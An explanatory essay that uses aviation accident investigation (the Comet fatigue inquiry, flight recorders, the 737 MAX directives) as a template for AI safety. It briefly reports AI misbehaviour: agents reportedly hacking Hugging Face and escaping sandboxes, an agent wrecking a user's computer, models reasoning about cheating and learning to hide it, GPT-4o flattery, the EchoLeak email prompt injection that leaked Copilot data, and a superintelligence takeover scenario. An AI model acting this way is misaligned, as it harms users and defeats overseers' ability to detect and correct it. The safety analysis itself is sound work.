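# Safety learned from crashes in aviation and medicine as a template for AI

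## The argument from safe flying to safe AI

Learning from accidents is one of the main ways dangerous technologies become safer. Investigators work out why an aircraft crashed or a patient died, engineers and regulators correct the cause, and everyone who runs the same equipment hears about it. Commercial aviation is the standard example, and anesthesiologists and nuclear operators have used versions of the method. Some researchers expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to become safe in this way too, but others think its worst failure might leave nobody able to learn from it.

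The airlines' safety record makes the comparison attractive. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT measured the risk of flying as deaths per passenger boarding, which is a passenger's chance of being killed on a flight. Their count includes deliberate attacks as well as accidents, according to the MIT News article *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*.

| Period | Passenger boardings for each death |
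|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39 in fifty years, or by roughly half every decade. It also fell in countries with poorer records, but in 2018–2022 the group with the worst records still had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding as the group with the best.

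Deaths in a single year are a poor guide to the trend in air safety. Air accidents killed 12 people in 2017 and 473 in 2018, according to an earlier MIT News report on Barnett's work. For 2025, the International Air Transport Association (IATA) counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights, including tail strikes and other events that badly damaged an aircraft without killing anyone. Eight of the accidents were fatal, killing 394 people on board, about twice the five-year average. Two crashes accounted for more than three quarters of those deaths. Over longer periods, the rate fell from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

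### The loop behind the record

The safety of flying is usually explained by a repeated process. Something fails, most of the system survives, investigators find the cause, the fix reaches everyone who flies the same equipment, and flying continues. *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (James Higgins, 2025) gives a simple example. In the early decades of aviation, pilots sometimes forgot to lower the landing gear and landed on the aircraft's belly. The industry responded with a system that warns pilots when the gear is not safely down, and it protects even pilots who have never heard of those accidents.

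Many people died in the crashes that aviation learned from. Higgins puts the toll of civil aviation at about 185,000 deaths since powered flight began. More recently, the industry has tried to learn in the same way from flights that did not crash. In 1997 companies, unions and government agencies in the United States formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, whose members agreed that airlines would share safety data and would not compete on safety. Analysts now study recordings from ordinary flights for problems such as runway approaches that are becoming too fast or badly aligned, so that they can correct a problem while it is causing near misses rather than accidents.

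Learning from crashes depends on the crashes staying small relative to the system around them. An airliner usually carries no more than a few hundred people. A crash kills some or all of those aboard and sometimes people on the ground, but it leaves the rest of the fleet, the engineers who designed the aircraft, their drawings and test results, and the regulator who can order a change. The worst crash of 2025, Air India flight 171, killed 241 people on board, and tens of millions of other flights went ahead that year. The damage was terrible but bounded, meaning it was limited enough in place and size that the people and institutions who must learn from it survived.

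The improvement is easier to establish than how much of it came from this loop. Barnett and Reig Torra measured the trend but did not test explanations for it. Barnett suggests a mixture of extensive training, better technology such as collision-avoidance systems, and the work of bodies like the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates its accidents.

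States also investigate accidents less consistently than the simple account of the loop implies. IATA found that they completed only 63% of accident reports for 2019–2023 as the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, requires. Regions that completed more reports were not consistently safer. African states completed the smallest share (19%), and African airlines had the highest accident rate. But the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, completed the largest share (81%), and its airlines had the second-highest rate. This is weak evidence against the loop, because an airline can benefit from an investigation on another continent, which would blur any regional pattern even if the loop works well. The case for the loop therefore rests mostly on particular accidents, where one can trace a cause to a fix and check whether the same thing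 happened again.

### From turbojets to AI

A modern AI model is a mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of numbers, called weights. A training process, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the model performs better on vast amounts of text and other data. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A model becomes an agent when its developers connect it to software tools and let it take actions over many steps, such as searching files, running programs or sending messages, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. Deployment means making a model available for use, whether to the public or only to the developer's own staff. Many copies of a model can run at once on the same weights, so a flaw in the weights affects all of them, much as a design flaw affects every aircraft of a type.

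The best-known advocate of the aviation comparison is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks underlying today's AI. He was chief AI scientist at Meta and later founded AMI Labs. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he addressed the fear that a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, would escape human control as soon as it was switched on. He compared this to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960, putting a thousand people aboard without testing it, and hoping it would not blow up. No engineer would do that, and airliners became safe through decades of careful adjustment. He expects AI to become safe in the same way.

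He also argues that almost anyone can think of hundreds of ways a turbojet might fail, while very few people can design one that does not, or even follow the thermodynamics that explain why it does not. On this view, a long list of frightening AI scenarios is weak evidence that AI cannot be made safe, because it may only reflect that imagining failures is easier than engineering a safe system.

LeCun has argued on social media that reliability always comes from continuous, iterative refinement. Engineers build a prototype, try it on a small scale, deploy it to a limited extent, fix what goes wrong and then deploy it widely. He says mistakes along the way may hurt some people, as mistakes with cars and airplanes did, but will not wipe out humanity. TIME's editors added a note to the interview pointing out that aviation's trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. LeCun's argument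 is compatible with those deaths, because he claims only that humanity will survive to learn from its mistakes.

The argument is most persuasive as a claim about the order of events. If weaker systems come before stronger ones and fail for the same reasons, developers will meet each problem first in a form they can survive. LeCun expects this order. In a conversation with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he said that human-level AI would not arrive as a single event, and that machines at the level of a rat or a cat would come earlier and leave time to work out their safety. In Seoul in October 2026 he again described progress as gradual. Park Ji-eun (2026) reported for the Korean outlet inews24 that he also said developing AI is safer than building jets, given proper safety standards.

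Thompson objected to the comparison because aviation is among the most heavily regulated industries in the world. A manufacturer must satisfy many requirements before a new engine carries passengers, whereas AI companies face very little of this. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance does go through testing and government approval, and that chatbots do not because their risk of major harm is small. This reply is fair for medical software but less convincing for frontier models, which now act as agents as well as chatbots and which people can put to uses that have not gone through any approval process. Higgins, who is sympathetic to the comparison, thinks AI companies resemble the early aviation firms, each working on safety alone and mostly after something has gone wrong. He wants them to form their own version of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team and to put a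 button in every AI product for reporting unsafe results.

A further difficulty is that LeCun's estimate applies to a kind of AI that people have yet to build. He told Thompson that the odds of an AI system doing something dangerous to at least some people are about the same as the odds that one's next jetliner will blow up. The system he was describing would pursue an explicit objective within guardrails that it could not break. He contrasted it with large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots and agents, whose objectives he called weakly specified. He also conceded that designing the guardrails is not a solved problem. The experience that developers are now gathering therefore comes from a different design than the one his forecast covers.

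The events of 2026 have not changed LeCun's mind. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own, one of several such incidents. In an interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called the incidents "totally preventable" and said the sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments meant to contain the agents during testing, were leaky and badly designed. If he is right, the incidents fit his argument fairly well, because the harm was limited and came from a design fault that engineers can repair. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, are deeply worried about AI's risks.

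### Less time, and more ways to fail

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) takes a position between LeCun's and the pessimists'. He agrees that demand for safety will grow as people use AI for more serious things, but doubts that this will be enough. Aviation had strong incentives to become safe, yet it took about 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometer roughly a hundredfold. (Barak puts the present rate at one fatal accident in 16 million flights, well below IATA's figure, but his argument is about how long the improvement took.) He writes that AI may go from bicycles to spaceships in a decade. By a rough calculation, developers would have to halve AI's failure rate about once a year to achieve aviation's 39-fold improvement in five years.

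They would also have to agree on what to count. An airline can track one outcome, whether the aircraft landed safely. A general-purpose AI can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can, and Barak lists physical harm through misuse, misinformation, social upheaval and AI systems that cause harm on their own. A developer might well make one of these harms rarer while another became more common, and a single overall rate would not show the change.

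Barak nevertheless thinks humanity could survive a superintelligence with bad aims, so long as well-behaved systems of similar ability, with more computing power behind them, opposed it. He argues that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. With its present weapons, North Korea might have ruled much of the world two hundred years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. He accepts that if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity, it would succeed. A balance of power would therefore limit the damage from AI, but less reliably than an aircraft's size limits the damage from a crash, because people would have to keep the balance in their favor.

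Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, holds that if people lose control of the future to smarter systems that do not want them to flourish, they will not get it back. Such a failure would allow no correction or second attempt, and it is central to the case that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has long made against LeCun's view.

The two sides mainly disagree about how much warning people would get and whether a company like Meta would really stop if it could not make its AI safe, as a commenter on Mowshowitz's post pointed out. Neither general confidence in engineering nor general alarm settles these questions. It helps more to ask what made learning possible in aviation and then look for the same conditions in AI.

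### Seven conditions

Learning from accidents depends on the following conditions, and each of the ten cases below tests one or more of them.

1. Damage is bounded. The failure harms a limited number of people in a limited place, and those who must learn from it survive.
2. Investigators can find the cause. The failure leaves enough evidence, in wreckage, recordings or logs, to show what happened and why.
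3. The design stays stable. Next year's system is similar enough to the one that failed for the lesson still to apply.
4. People report failures and share them. This includes incidents that harmed nobody, and it includes telling competitors.
5. Someone makes the fix happen. A regulator, an insurer or the industry itself can compel those who would rather not pay for it.
6. There is enough comparable experience to count. One can set the number of failures against exposure, the amount of use in flights, miles or tasks, and see whether the rate is falling.
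7. The cause does not adapt to the fix. Metal fatigue works the same way after a repair as before it, while a hijacker can look for a way around a new lock.

Most of these conditions are matters of degree, and an industry can fall short on several and still improve. Airlines carried passengers for decades before the Commercial Aviation Safety Team existed, and many states still do not complete their accident reports properly. An industry has less room to fall short on bounded damage, because it can fix a poor reporting system after an accident only if people survive to do so.

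## How the Comet crashes were explained, and what an AI failure leaves behind

In May 1952 the British de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time, so its cabin had to hold air at far higher pressure than the air outside. Within two years three Comets had broken up in flight. Investigators found the cause even though there were no survivors or flight recorders and most of the evidence was on the seabed. Their work shows what it can take to meet the second condition, that investigators can find the cause.

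### Back in service without an answer

On January 10, 1954, a Comet flying from Rome to London broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), stopped its Comet services at once. It set up a committee with de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which certified British aircraft, to work out what might have gone wrong.

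According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), the committee thought engine fire was the most likely cause, but it also considered violent vibration of the control surfaces, gusts, faulty flying controls, metal fatigue in the wings and defective window panels. Engineers modified the aircraft against these dangers and even fitted steel plate around the engines in case a turbine blade broke, although no blade in that type of engine ever had. The committee saw no reason to suspect the main structure of the cabin.

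Lord Brabazon, who chaired the Air Registration Board, told the minister that the changes covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested". The government's safety advisers accepted that nobody had found the cause but saw no justification for special restrictions. The Comets returned to service on March 23, while much of the wreckage was still under water.

Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, at about the same height and the same time after leaving Rome, killing all 21 people on board. BOAC stopped its flights again and the government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness. The engineers had been conscientious, but the list of guesses they worked from did not include the actual cause.

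They had left it out partly because of a reassuring test. Metal fatigue is the weakening caused by repeating a load that the metal could easily bear once. Every flight pressurized and depressurized the Comet's cabin. In 1953 de Havilland had put a front section of cabin through about 16,000 of these cycles before it cracked at the corner of a window. The company expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights in its life, so the margin looked ample.

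### The tank and the seabed

On April 18, Sir Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research center at Farnborough, decided to test a complete cabin. His staff took a Comet that had already made 1,230 flights, put its cabin in a large tank and filled both with water. They then repeatedly pumped more water into the cabin and let it out again to imitate the pressure changes of successive flights, while other equipment bent the wings as gusts would. They used water because a cabin full of air would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb. Water hardly compresses, so a cabin full of it bursts gently and leaves the evidence in place.

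The tests began in early June, and by June 24 the cabin had burst, according to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*. It had lasted about 3,057 flights, including those simulated in the tank. The tear began at the corner of an escape-hatch window. Algae from the water had discolored the metal there, which showed that a crack had been open for several cycles before it suddenly spread.

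Hall's staff then measured how much the skin stretched near the window corners. They estimated that normal cabin pressure put the edge of the skin under a stress of about 43,000 pounds per square inch, roughly two thirds of what would break the metal in a single pull. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but that was an average over two or three inches of skin, so it didn't show the higher stress at the edge.

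Investigators also had to explain why the section tested in 1953 had lasted 16,000 cycles. Before that test, de Havilland had pumped the same section up to twice its working pressure to prove its strength. The overload permanently stretched the metal at the corners, which then carried less stress each time the cabin was pressurized. This made the specimen more resistant to fatigue than the Comets in service, none of which had been overloaded in this way. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* calls the decision to reuse the specimen the significant misstep.

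The tank test showed that a Comet's cabin could fail from fatigue, but investigators needed the wreckage to confirm that this had happened in flight. Navy ships had been searching off Elba since January, using underwater television for the first time in such work. At Farnborough, investigators reassembled the pieces. Smears of cabin paint across the wings showed that the cabin had burst while the wings were still whole and the aircraft was flying more or less normally. They also launched wooden models that broke apart in the air, and compared how the pieces fell with the damage to the real ones.

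In July the searchers moved back along the flight path toward Rome, reasoning that the burst would have thrown some large pieces clear. In August an Italian fishing boat brought up part of the cabin roof containing two small windows for radio aerials. The skin had split through the corners of these windows, and experts found signs of fatigue beside a bolt hole at one of them. By the end of the month the searchers had recovered about 70% of the aircraft.

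### How sure the inquiry was

The court of inquiry, led by Lord Cohen, concluded that fatigue had burst the cabin of the Elba aircraft. Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, was not entirely convinced. If about 3,000 flights was a fair average life for a cabin, he thought it improbable that two would fail after only about 1,000. (The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 pressurized flights and the Naples aircraft 900.)

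The Farnborough investigators answered that structures built to the same drawings vary a good deal. Under high stress, the longest-lived may survive nine times as many cycles as the shortest-lived. The lives of the three Comets differed by a factor of just over three, and one tank test could not show whether its specimen was typical. Tye could not name a cause that the investigators had overlooked. He agreed that fatigue was the most probable explanation if they had ruled out everything else, and the court reasoned the same way.

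The evidence was weaker for the other two crashes. Searchers recovered very little of the Naples aircraft, which lay about 3,300 feet underwater, so the court relied mainly on the crash's resemblance to the one near Elba. A third Comet had broken up in a violent storm near Calcutta in May 1953, killing 43 people, and the storm remains the official cause.

One well-explained crash was still enough to change the rules. In February 1955 the minister accepted all the court's recommendations and told Parliament that pressurized aircraft would generally have to pass a tank test (Hansard, 1955). From July 1956 British rules required a fatigue test on a complete cabin that the manufacturer had not already used for strength tests, to prevent a repeat of the 1953 mistake.

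Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962), in *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*, put another Comet fuselage through 11,319 cycles and found cracks at sixteen window and hatch corners. By the time a crack was a quarter of an inch long, that part had used up about 90% of its life, so inspectors could not count on finding such cracks in time. This was a good argument for designing aircraft to survive a crack, as Boeing and other manufacturers did by building in alternative paths for the load. De Havilland shared what it had learned with the rest of the industry. The Comet did not carry airline passengers again until 1958, after a redesign.

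### What a recorder adds to wreckage

In 1954, David Warren, a chemist at a government aeronautical laboratory in Melbourne, attended a meeting about the Comet crashes. He realized that the people most likely to know what had happened were dead. He had recently seen a dictation machine that recorded on steel wire, and he proposed putting a similar recorder in a crashproof container to record cockpit voices and instrument readings.

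According to the National Museum of Australia, his managers showed little interest, and he worked on a prototype in his garage on weekends. A professionally built version held four hours of sound and took eight instrument readings four times a second. The device gained support in Britain after an official of the Air Registration Board saw it in 1958. In 1967 Australia became the first country to require both voice and data recorders in major aircraft.

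In the 1940s, American regulators twice ordered airlines to carry flight recorders and twice withdrew the order because no suitable device existed. Their 1957 rule succeeded, and it required large, high-flying airliners to record time, altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration. *Aviation Recorder Overview* (Grossi, 2006) describes how early recorders scratched these readings onto metal foil that moved about six inches an hour, so a whole accident might occupy a tenth of an inch. Grossi judged that the recorders could at best show what had happened, but not with much certainty why.

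Recorders improved slowly, and often only after further crashes. The FAA repeatedly rejected requests for improvements, citing cost. After two Boeing 737s crashed, in 1991 and 1994, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asked for recorders that captured both what the pilots did with the controls and how the control surfaces moved. By comparing the two, investigators can tell whether a pilot gave the wrong command or the aircraft failed to follow the right one. New American airliners must now record at least 88 parameters, and some recorders can track more than 1,000 others, according to the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*.

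A recorder with the original five parameters would probably have saved the Comet investigators time. It could have shown an ordinary climb that stopped abruptly, which would have made loss of control an unlikely explanation. But none of the five readings would have revealed a growing crack, so the investigators would still have needed the tank and the wreckage.

It also helps to have several records, because any one of them can fail. When a Lauda Air Boeing 767 crashed in Thailand in 1991, fire destroyed the flight data tape, but the voice recorder had picked up the crew discussing a problem with a thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing. Memory chips from the engine controls, which were not designed to survive a crash, held fault messages about the same reverser. Investigators of the 1998 Swissair crash off Nova Scotia were less lucky, because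 both recorders stopped nearly six minutes before the aircraft hit the water.

### Investigating without blame

The Comet court had to decide whether negligence had caused the accident, and it found that it had not. International practice now keeps that question out of safety investigations. Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention sets the rules for what this report calls a no-blame investigation, which aims to prevent future accidents and is kept separate from punishment and liability.

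Separating the investigation from decisions about liability helps investigators because the people who know most about a failure may also have the most to lose if it is explained. De Havilland helped Farnborough with the tank test that exposed the weakness in its design, and repaired the burst cabin so the tests could continue. A company might be less helpful if the same inquiry decided how much it had to pay.

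Carl Macrae, who studies safety at the University of Nottingham, wants AI to have investigators like those who examine air crashes. *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* (Macrae, 2021) contrasts them with people who look for a single culprit, whether a rogue machine or its human operator. Air crash investigators examine everything from the technology to the regulator. They involve the companies and other parties concerned but make the final decision on the findings.

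Annex 13 works less well at getting reports published. Final reports are generally due within a year, but the IATA figure of 63% for 2019–2023 shows how often states miss their obligations. In November 2026, Mark Searle, IATA's global director of safety, said that only about half of accidents had a published final report and that he saw no real progress, according to Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026). The two figures probably differ because they cover different accidents and apply different standards.

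China, for example, had still not published a final report on a China Eastern crash in 2022. Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, said investigating bodies usually blame unpublished reports on a shortage of expert staff, and that some cases are sensitive because someone may have brought the aircraft down on purpose. Airlines elsewhere cannot act on the cause of a crash if they never learn it.

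### What investigators of an AI failure have

When an AI agent causes harm, investigators have no wreckage to collect, but they may have detailed records and an intact copy of the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) groups the causes of such incidents into those in the system itself, such as flawed training data; those in the circumstances, such as malicious text on a web page; and errors in handling the task, such as misunderstanding an instruction. The paper describes three kinds of data that investigators need to tell these causes apart.

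| Data | What it includes | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, material the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions, with times | What the agent did and what may have prompted it |
| System documentation and access | Model version, settings, training methods, records of changes and, in serious cases, access to the model | Whether the design or a recent update contributed |
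| Tool information | The tools available, their permissions, their state before and after, and any errors | Whether a tool failed or gave the agent too much power |

Public information about AI failures usually lacks most of this. In 2025 researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. An attacker could hide instructions in an email and make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw. From the public record, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's filters had missed the attack, but not whether the model had misidentified the hidden text as a request from the user or had identified it as something else and followed it anyway. A fix for one of these faults might not cure the other.

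Developers may also delete the evidence before anyone asks for it. In 2025 Anthropic kept its business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers have nothing stored. American air traffic control recordings are also kept for 30 days, but everyone knows at once when an airliner has crashed, so officials can save the recording before it is deleted. People may take longer to notice an AI agent's mistake. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep full logs for an initial period, and for longer when the agent handles risky work such as financial decisions.

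### Running the failure again

AI investigators have a great advantage over crash investigators because, if the developer has saved the weights, they can rerun the same model on the same inputs in a sealed environment. Most models choose their words with some randomness, so a single rerun proves little, but investigators can repeat it thousands of times and count how often the failure recurs. They can then change one detail and repeat the runs. If an agent leaked data in 300 of 1,000 runs with a suspicious email in its inbox and in none of 1,000 runs without it, investigators would have strong evidence that the email set off the leak.

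Lord Cohen's court considered it virtually impracticable to test large numbers of Comet cabins, so a single burst in the tank left room for Tye's doubts. Every copy of an AI model has exactly the same weights, so investigators do not have to allow for differences between specimens.

Investigators do have to reproduce the surroundings. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's computer that altered the system until the machine became unusable. To replay that event faithfully, investigators would need a copy of the computer as it was beforehand, the model's exact version and settings, and the software linking the model to its tools. De Havilland's 1953 test shows why such details matter, because its specimen differed from a Comet in service in a way that nobody had thought important. Outside investigators would also need the developer's cooperation, and regulators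 may lack the expertise to use whatever access they get.

Even a perfect replay mainly shows which inputs lead to the failure. The cause of the model's response to them is spread across billions of weights, and no single weight is equivalent to the cracked corner of a Comet's window. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI had the weights, the training data and a record of every change, but it could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had caused the problem in combination.

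Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives investigators something like a cockpit voice recording. OpenAI's researchers found models discussing how to cheat on a task in their written reasoning before doing so. But this text does not always reflect the process that produced the model's answer. The same researchers found that penalizing a model for thoughts about cheating can teach it to hide its misbehavior, so a developer who trains a model this way may destroy evidence that an investigator would later want. Investigators can check the written reasoning against the log of the agent's actions, which shows what the agent did.

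Interpretability research tries to read a model's internal activity directly. If it worked well enough, it could help explain AI failures as examining the broken metal helped explain the Comet crashes, but it cannot do so yet. Ezell and colleagues suggest that investigators may need to rerun an incident to learn which concepts explain the model's behavior, though they acknowledge that researchers still have a limited understanding of why agents fail.

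This limits what a developer can learn from a failure. The Comet inquiry found a cause general enough to guide the design of later aircraft. Engineers had to keep stress low around openings in the cabin and test whole cabins for fatigue. An AI developer who knows only which inputs set off a failure can block those inputs or retrain the model, but different wording might still produce the same behavior. In that respect the developer is closer to BOAC's committee in March 1954 than to Lord Cohen's court, although the developer can test each guess thousands of times before putting the model back into service.

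## The Boeing 737 MAX and orders that fix a whole fleet

Once investigators know why an aircraft crashed, engineers have to correct the fault in every other aircraft that shares it. They can do so because aircraft of one type are nearly identical and stay in service for decades. This stability of design is the third condition. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 show how a fix can fail when a design has changed more than people assume. The response to a software fault in the Airbus A320 in 2025 shows how quickly orders to fix a whole fleet can work.

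### From certificate to directive

A regulator approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described its process in written answers to Congress (U.S. House of Representatives, 2020). FAA officials decide which rules apply to the design, plan how to check it against them, oversee the analysis and testing, and make the final decision. The FAA delegates about 94% of the analysis and testing, much of it on routine items such as seats and galleys. Large manufacturers have their own authorized staff to do this work. The manufacturer also needs a production certificate, which requires it to build every aircraft to the same standard.

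A company that changes an approved design can often apply for an amended certificate instead of a new one. The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967 and the MAX, its twelfth derivative, in 2017. According to the FAA, amended certificates let manufacturers build on designs that have proved safe and let officials concentrate on what is new.

If a certified aircraft turns out to have a dangerous fault, the regulator can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, change or ground every aircraft of that type.

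1. Report. A crash, a failure in flight or the manufacturer's own analysis brings the fault to the regulator's attention.
2. Risk assessment. Engineers estimate how often the fault might cause an accident and how many people might die. A review board considers their estimate.
3. Order. In an emergency the regulator sends the directive straight to owners and operators. Otherwise it usually publishes a proposal and invites comments first.
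4. Deadline. The directive sets a time limit, which may be days or years.
5. Compliance. Operators do the work on every aircraft covered, and an aircraft that misses the deadline must stay on the ground.

The FAA asks on its review board form whether a mechanic could move the faulty part to another aircraft, because this might spread the fault to an aircraft the order does not cover.

### The order that left the software alone

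On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had activated flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) more than 20 times as the pilots tried to counteract it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, is the most detailed account of what followed the crash.

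Boeing had added MCAS to change how the MAX handled when its nose was high. The software took readings from an angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. When the angle was too large, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The MAX had two sensors, but MCAS relied on only one, so a single false reading could send the aircraft toward the ground. Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS, because in 2016 Boeing got the FAA's approval to leave it out of their operating manual.

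On November 7 the FAA issued *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2018-23-51* (2018), which warned that one wrong reading could cause repeated nose-down commands and "possible impact with terrain". AVweb's *Emergency AD Issued On B737 Max* reported that operators had three days to revise their manuals but could keep flying. The revision instructed pilots to use the procedure for a runaway stabilizer, a known emergency in which the stabilizer moves when nobody has commanded it, and the software was left unchanged.

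The directive did not mention MCAS. FAA staff had removed the name from a draft, and the agency later said that a term missing from their manuals might have confused pilots in an emergency. But Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that the signs of an MCAS failure differed significantly from those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer, so pilots would take longer to recognize the problem. The directive did list nine signs to look for, but one of them, an alert that the two sensors disagreed, did not work on most MAX aircraft. Three days after the directive, Boeing described MCAS to its customers, many of whom had asked for more information.

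The MAX was similar enough to earlier 737s to receive an amended certificate, and the FAA and Boeing relied on a lesson from those planes. Pilots had long trained for a runaway stabilizer, and the FAA regarded an MCAS failure as another case of it. But the false reading that set off MCAS also set off other warnings, which made it harder for pilots to recognize that the old procedure was the right one.

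An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that the FAA initially kept the review of MCAS safety documents for itself, then delegated it to Boeing. The panel believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It also recommended that regulators assess how every change to an aircraft affects the whole aircraft.

### An estimate of fifteen crashes

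In December 2018, FAA engineers estimated that if Boeing never fixed the software, the MAX would have more than 15 fatal crashes over about 30 years, even with the emergency directive in force. Those crashes would kill more than 2,900 people (2,920.9 on the FAA's own form, reproduced in the House hearing record). The estimate assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft.

The FAA had already decided that Boeing must change the design to prevent those deaths, and it expected the new software by July 2019. On the same form, its staff judged the risk low enough for flights to continue until then. A rough calculation helps explain that judgment. Only a few hundred MAX aircraft were in service, so the estimate implied a chance of a few percent that another would crash before the fix arrived.

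That reassuring figure depended heavily on the engineers' assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS activated by mistake. If they had assumed one in ten, the estimate would have been about ten times as high.

Boeing had evidence that the assumption was too optimistic. In its guidance, the FAA assumed that pilots would respond to a runaway stabilizer within four seconds, but in a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". The House committee found no record that Boeing had told the FAA about the test. John Cox, a pilot and accident investigator, testified that a MAX crew would face about seven failures at once as the aircraft left the ground, including loud, violent shaking of the control column.

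Later reviews found problems beyond this one calculation. A National Academy of Sciences report criticized the training and expertise behind the FAA's risk assessments, according to FLYING's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems*. A Department of Transportation review cited a lack of measurable data on how people behave, according to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*. Engineers can test how often a sensor fails more easily than how often a surprised crew responds correctly.

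On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The crash closely resembled the Lion Air crash. Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387.

Cox saw this as a repeat of a failure from the 1990s. The same fault brought down two older 737s, one in 1991 and another in 1994, and the second crash happened because investigators had not learned all they could from the first. Investigators had much better evidence after Lion Air. Their inquiry was not complete, but there were already strong signs that a single failure could set off several warnings and make the aircraft hard to handle. The FAA knew enough to require a new design, but it trusted its temporary fix too much.

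### Grounding and return

The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019. The Department of Transportation's review found that, after the second crash, officials waited for more detailed data and did not overrule staff who wanted to act sooner.

In November 2018 a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the permanent fix would be ready in "maybe six weeks-ish", but the FAA ended up spending 20 months reviewing the flight-control system. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) records that the agency worked with Boeing, airlines, foreign regulators and independent panels to identify seven safety issues that contributed to the crashes. Tests of Boeing's first proposed changes led to a broader review of MCAS and then to a more extensive redesign, in which the software used two flight-control computers at once.

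The FAA published its plan for comment in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) and made it binding that November. Before a grounded MAX could carry passengers again, the FAA's final directive (2020) required its operator to:

- install new software for the flight-control computers and the cockpit displays;
- add new and revised procedures to the flight manual;
- change the routing of the wiring that controls the stabilizer;
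- test the angle-of-attack sensors;
- make a flight to check that the aircraft was ready for service.

This was a much fuller response than the 2018 directive. It changed the aircraft as well as the instructions for flying it, and it addressed weaknesses that neither crash alone would have forced Boeing to correct. Regulators could also apply it to the whole fleet, because every MAX had the same basic equipment and they knew who operated each one.

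### Six thousand aircraft in a weekend

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 suddenly lost altitude and diverted to Tampa. Fifteen people reported injuries, according to Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025). Airbus (2025) concluded that intense solar radiation might corrupt data the flight controls needed. In the worst case, the elevators (the hinged tail surfaces that raise or lower the nose) might move without a command and overstress the aircraft.

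The weakness was in a computer that controls the elevators and the ailerons, the wing surfaces that make an aircraft roll. A software update had introduced it, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026). On November 28, Airbus asked operators to act at once and EASA issued an emergency directive. The directive covered about 6,000 aircraft, and operators had to fix each one before its first flight on November 30, ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025) reported.

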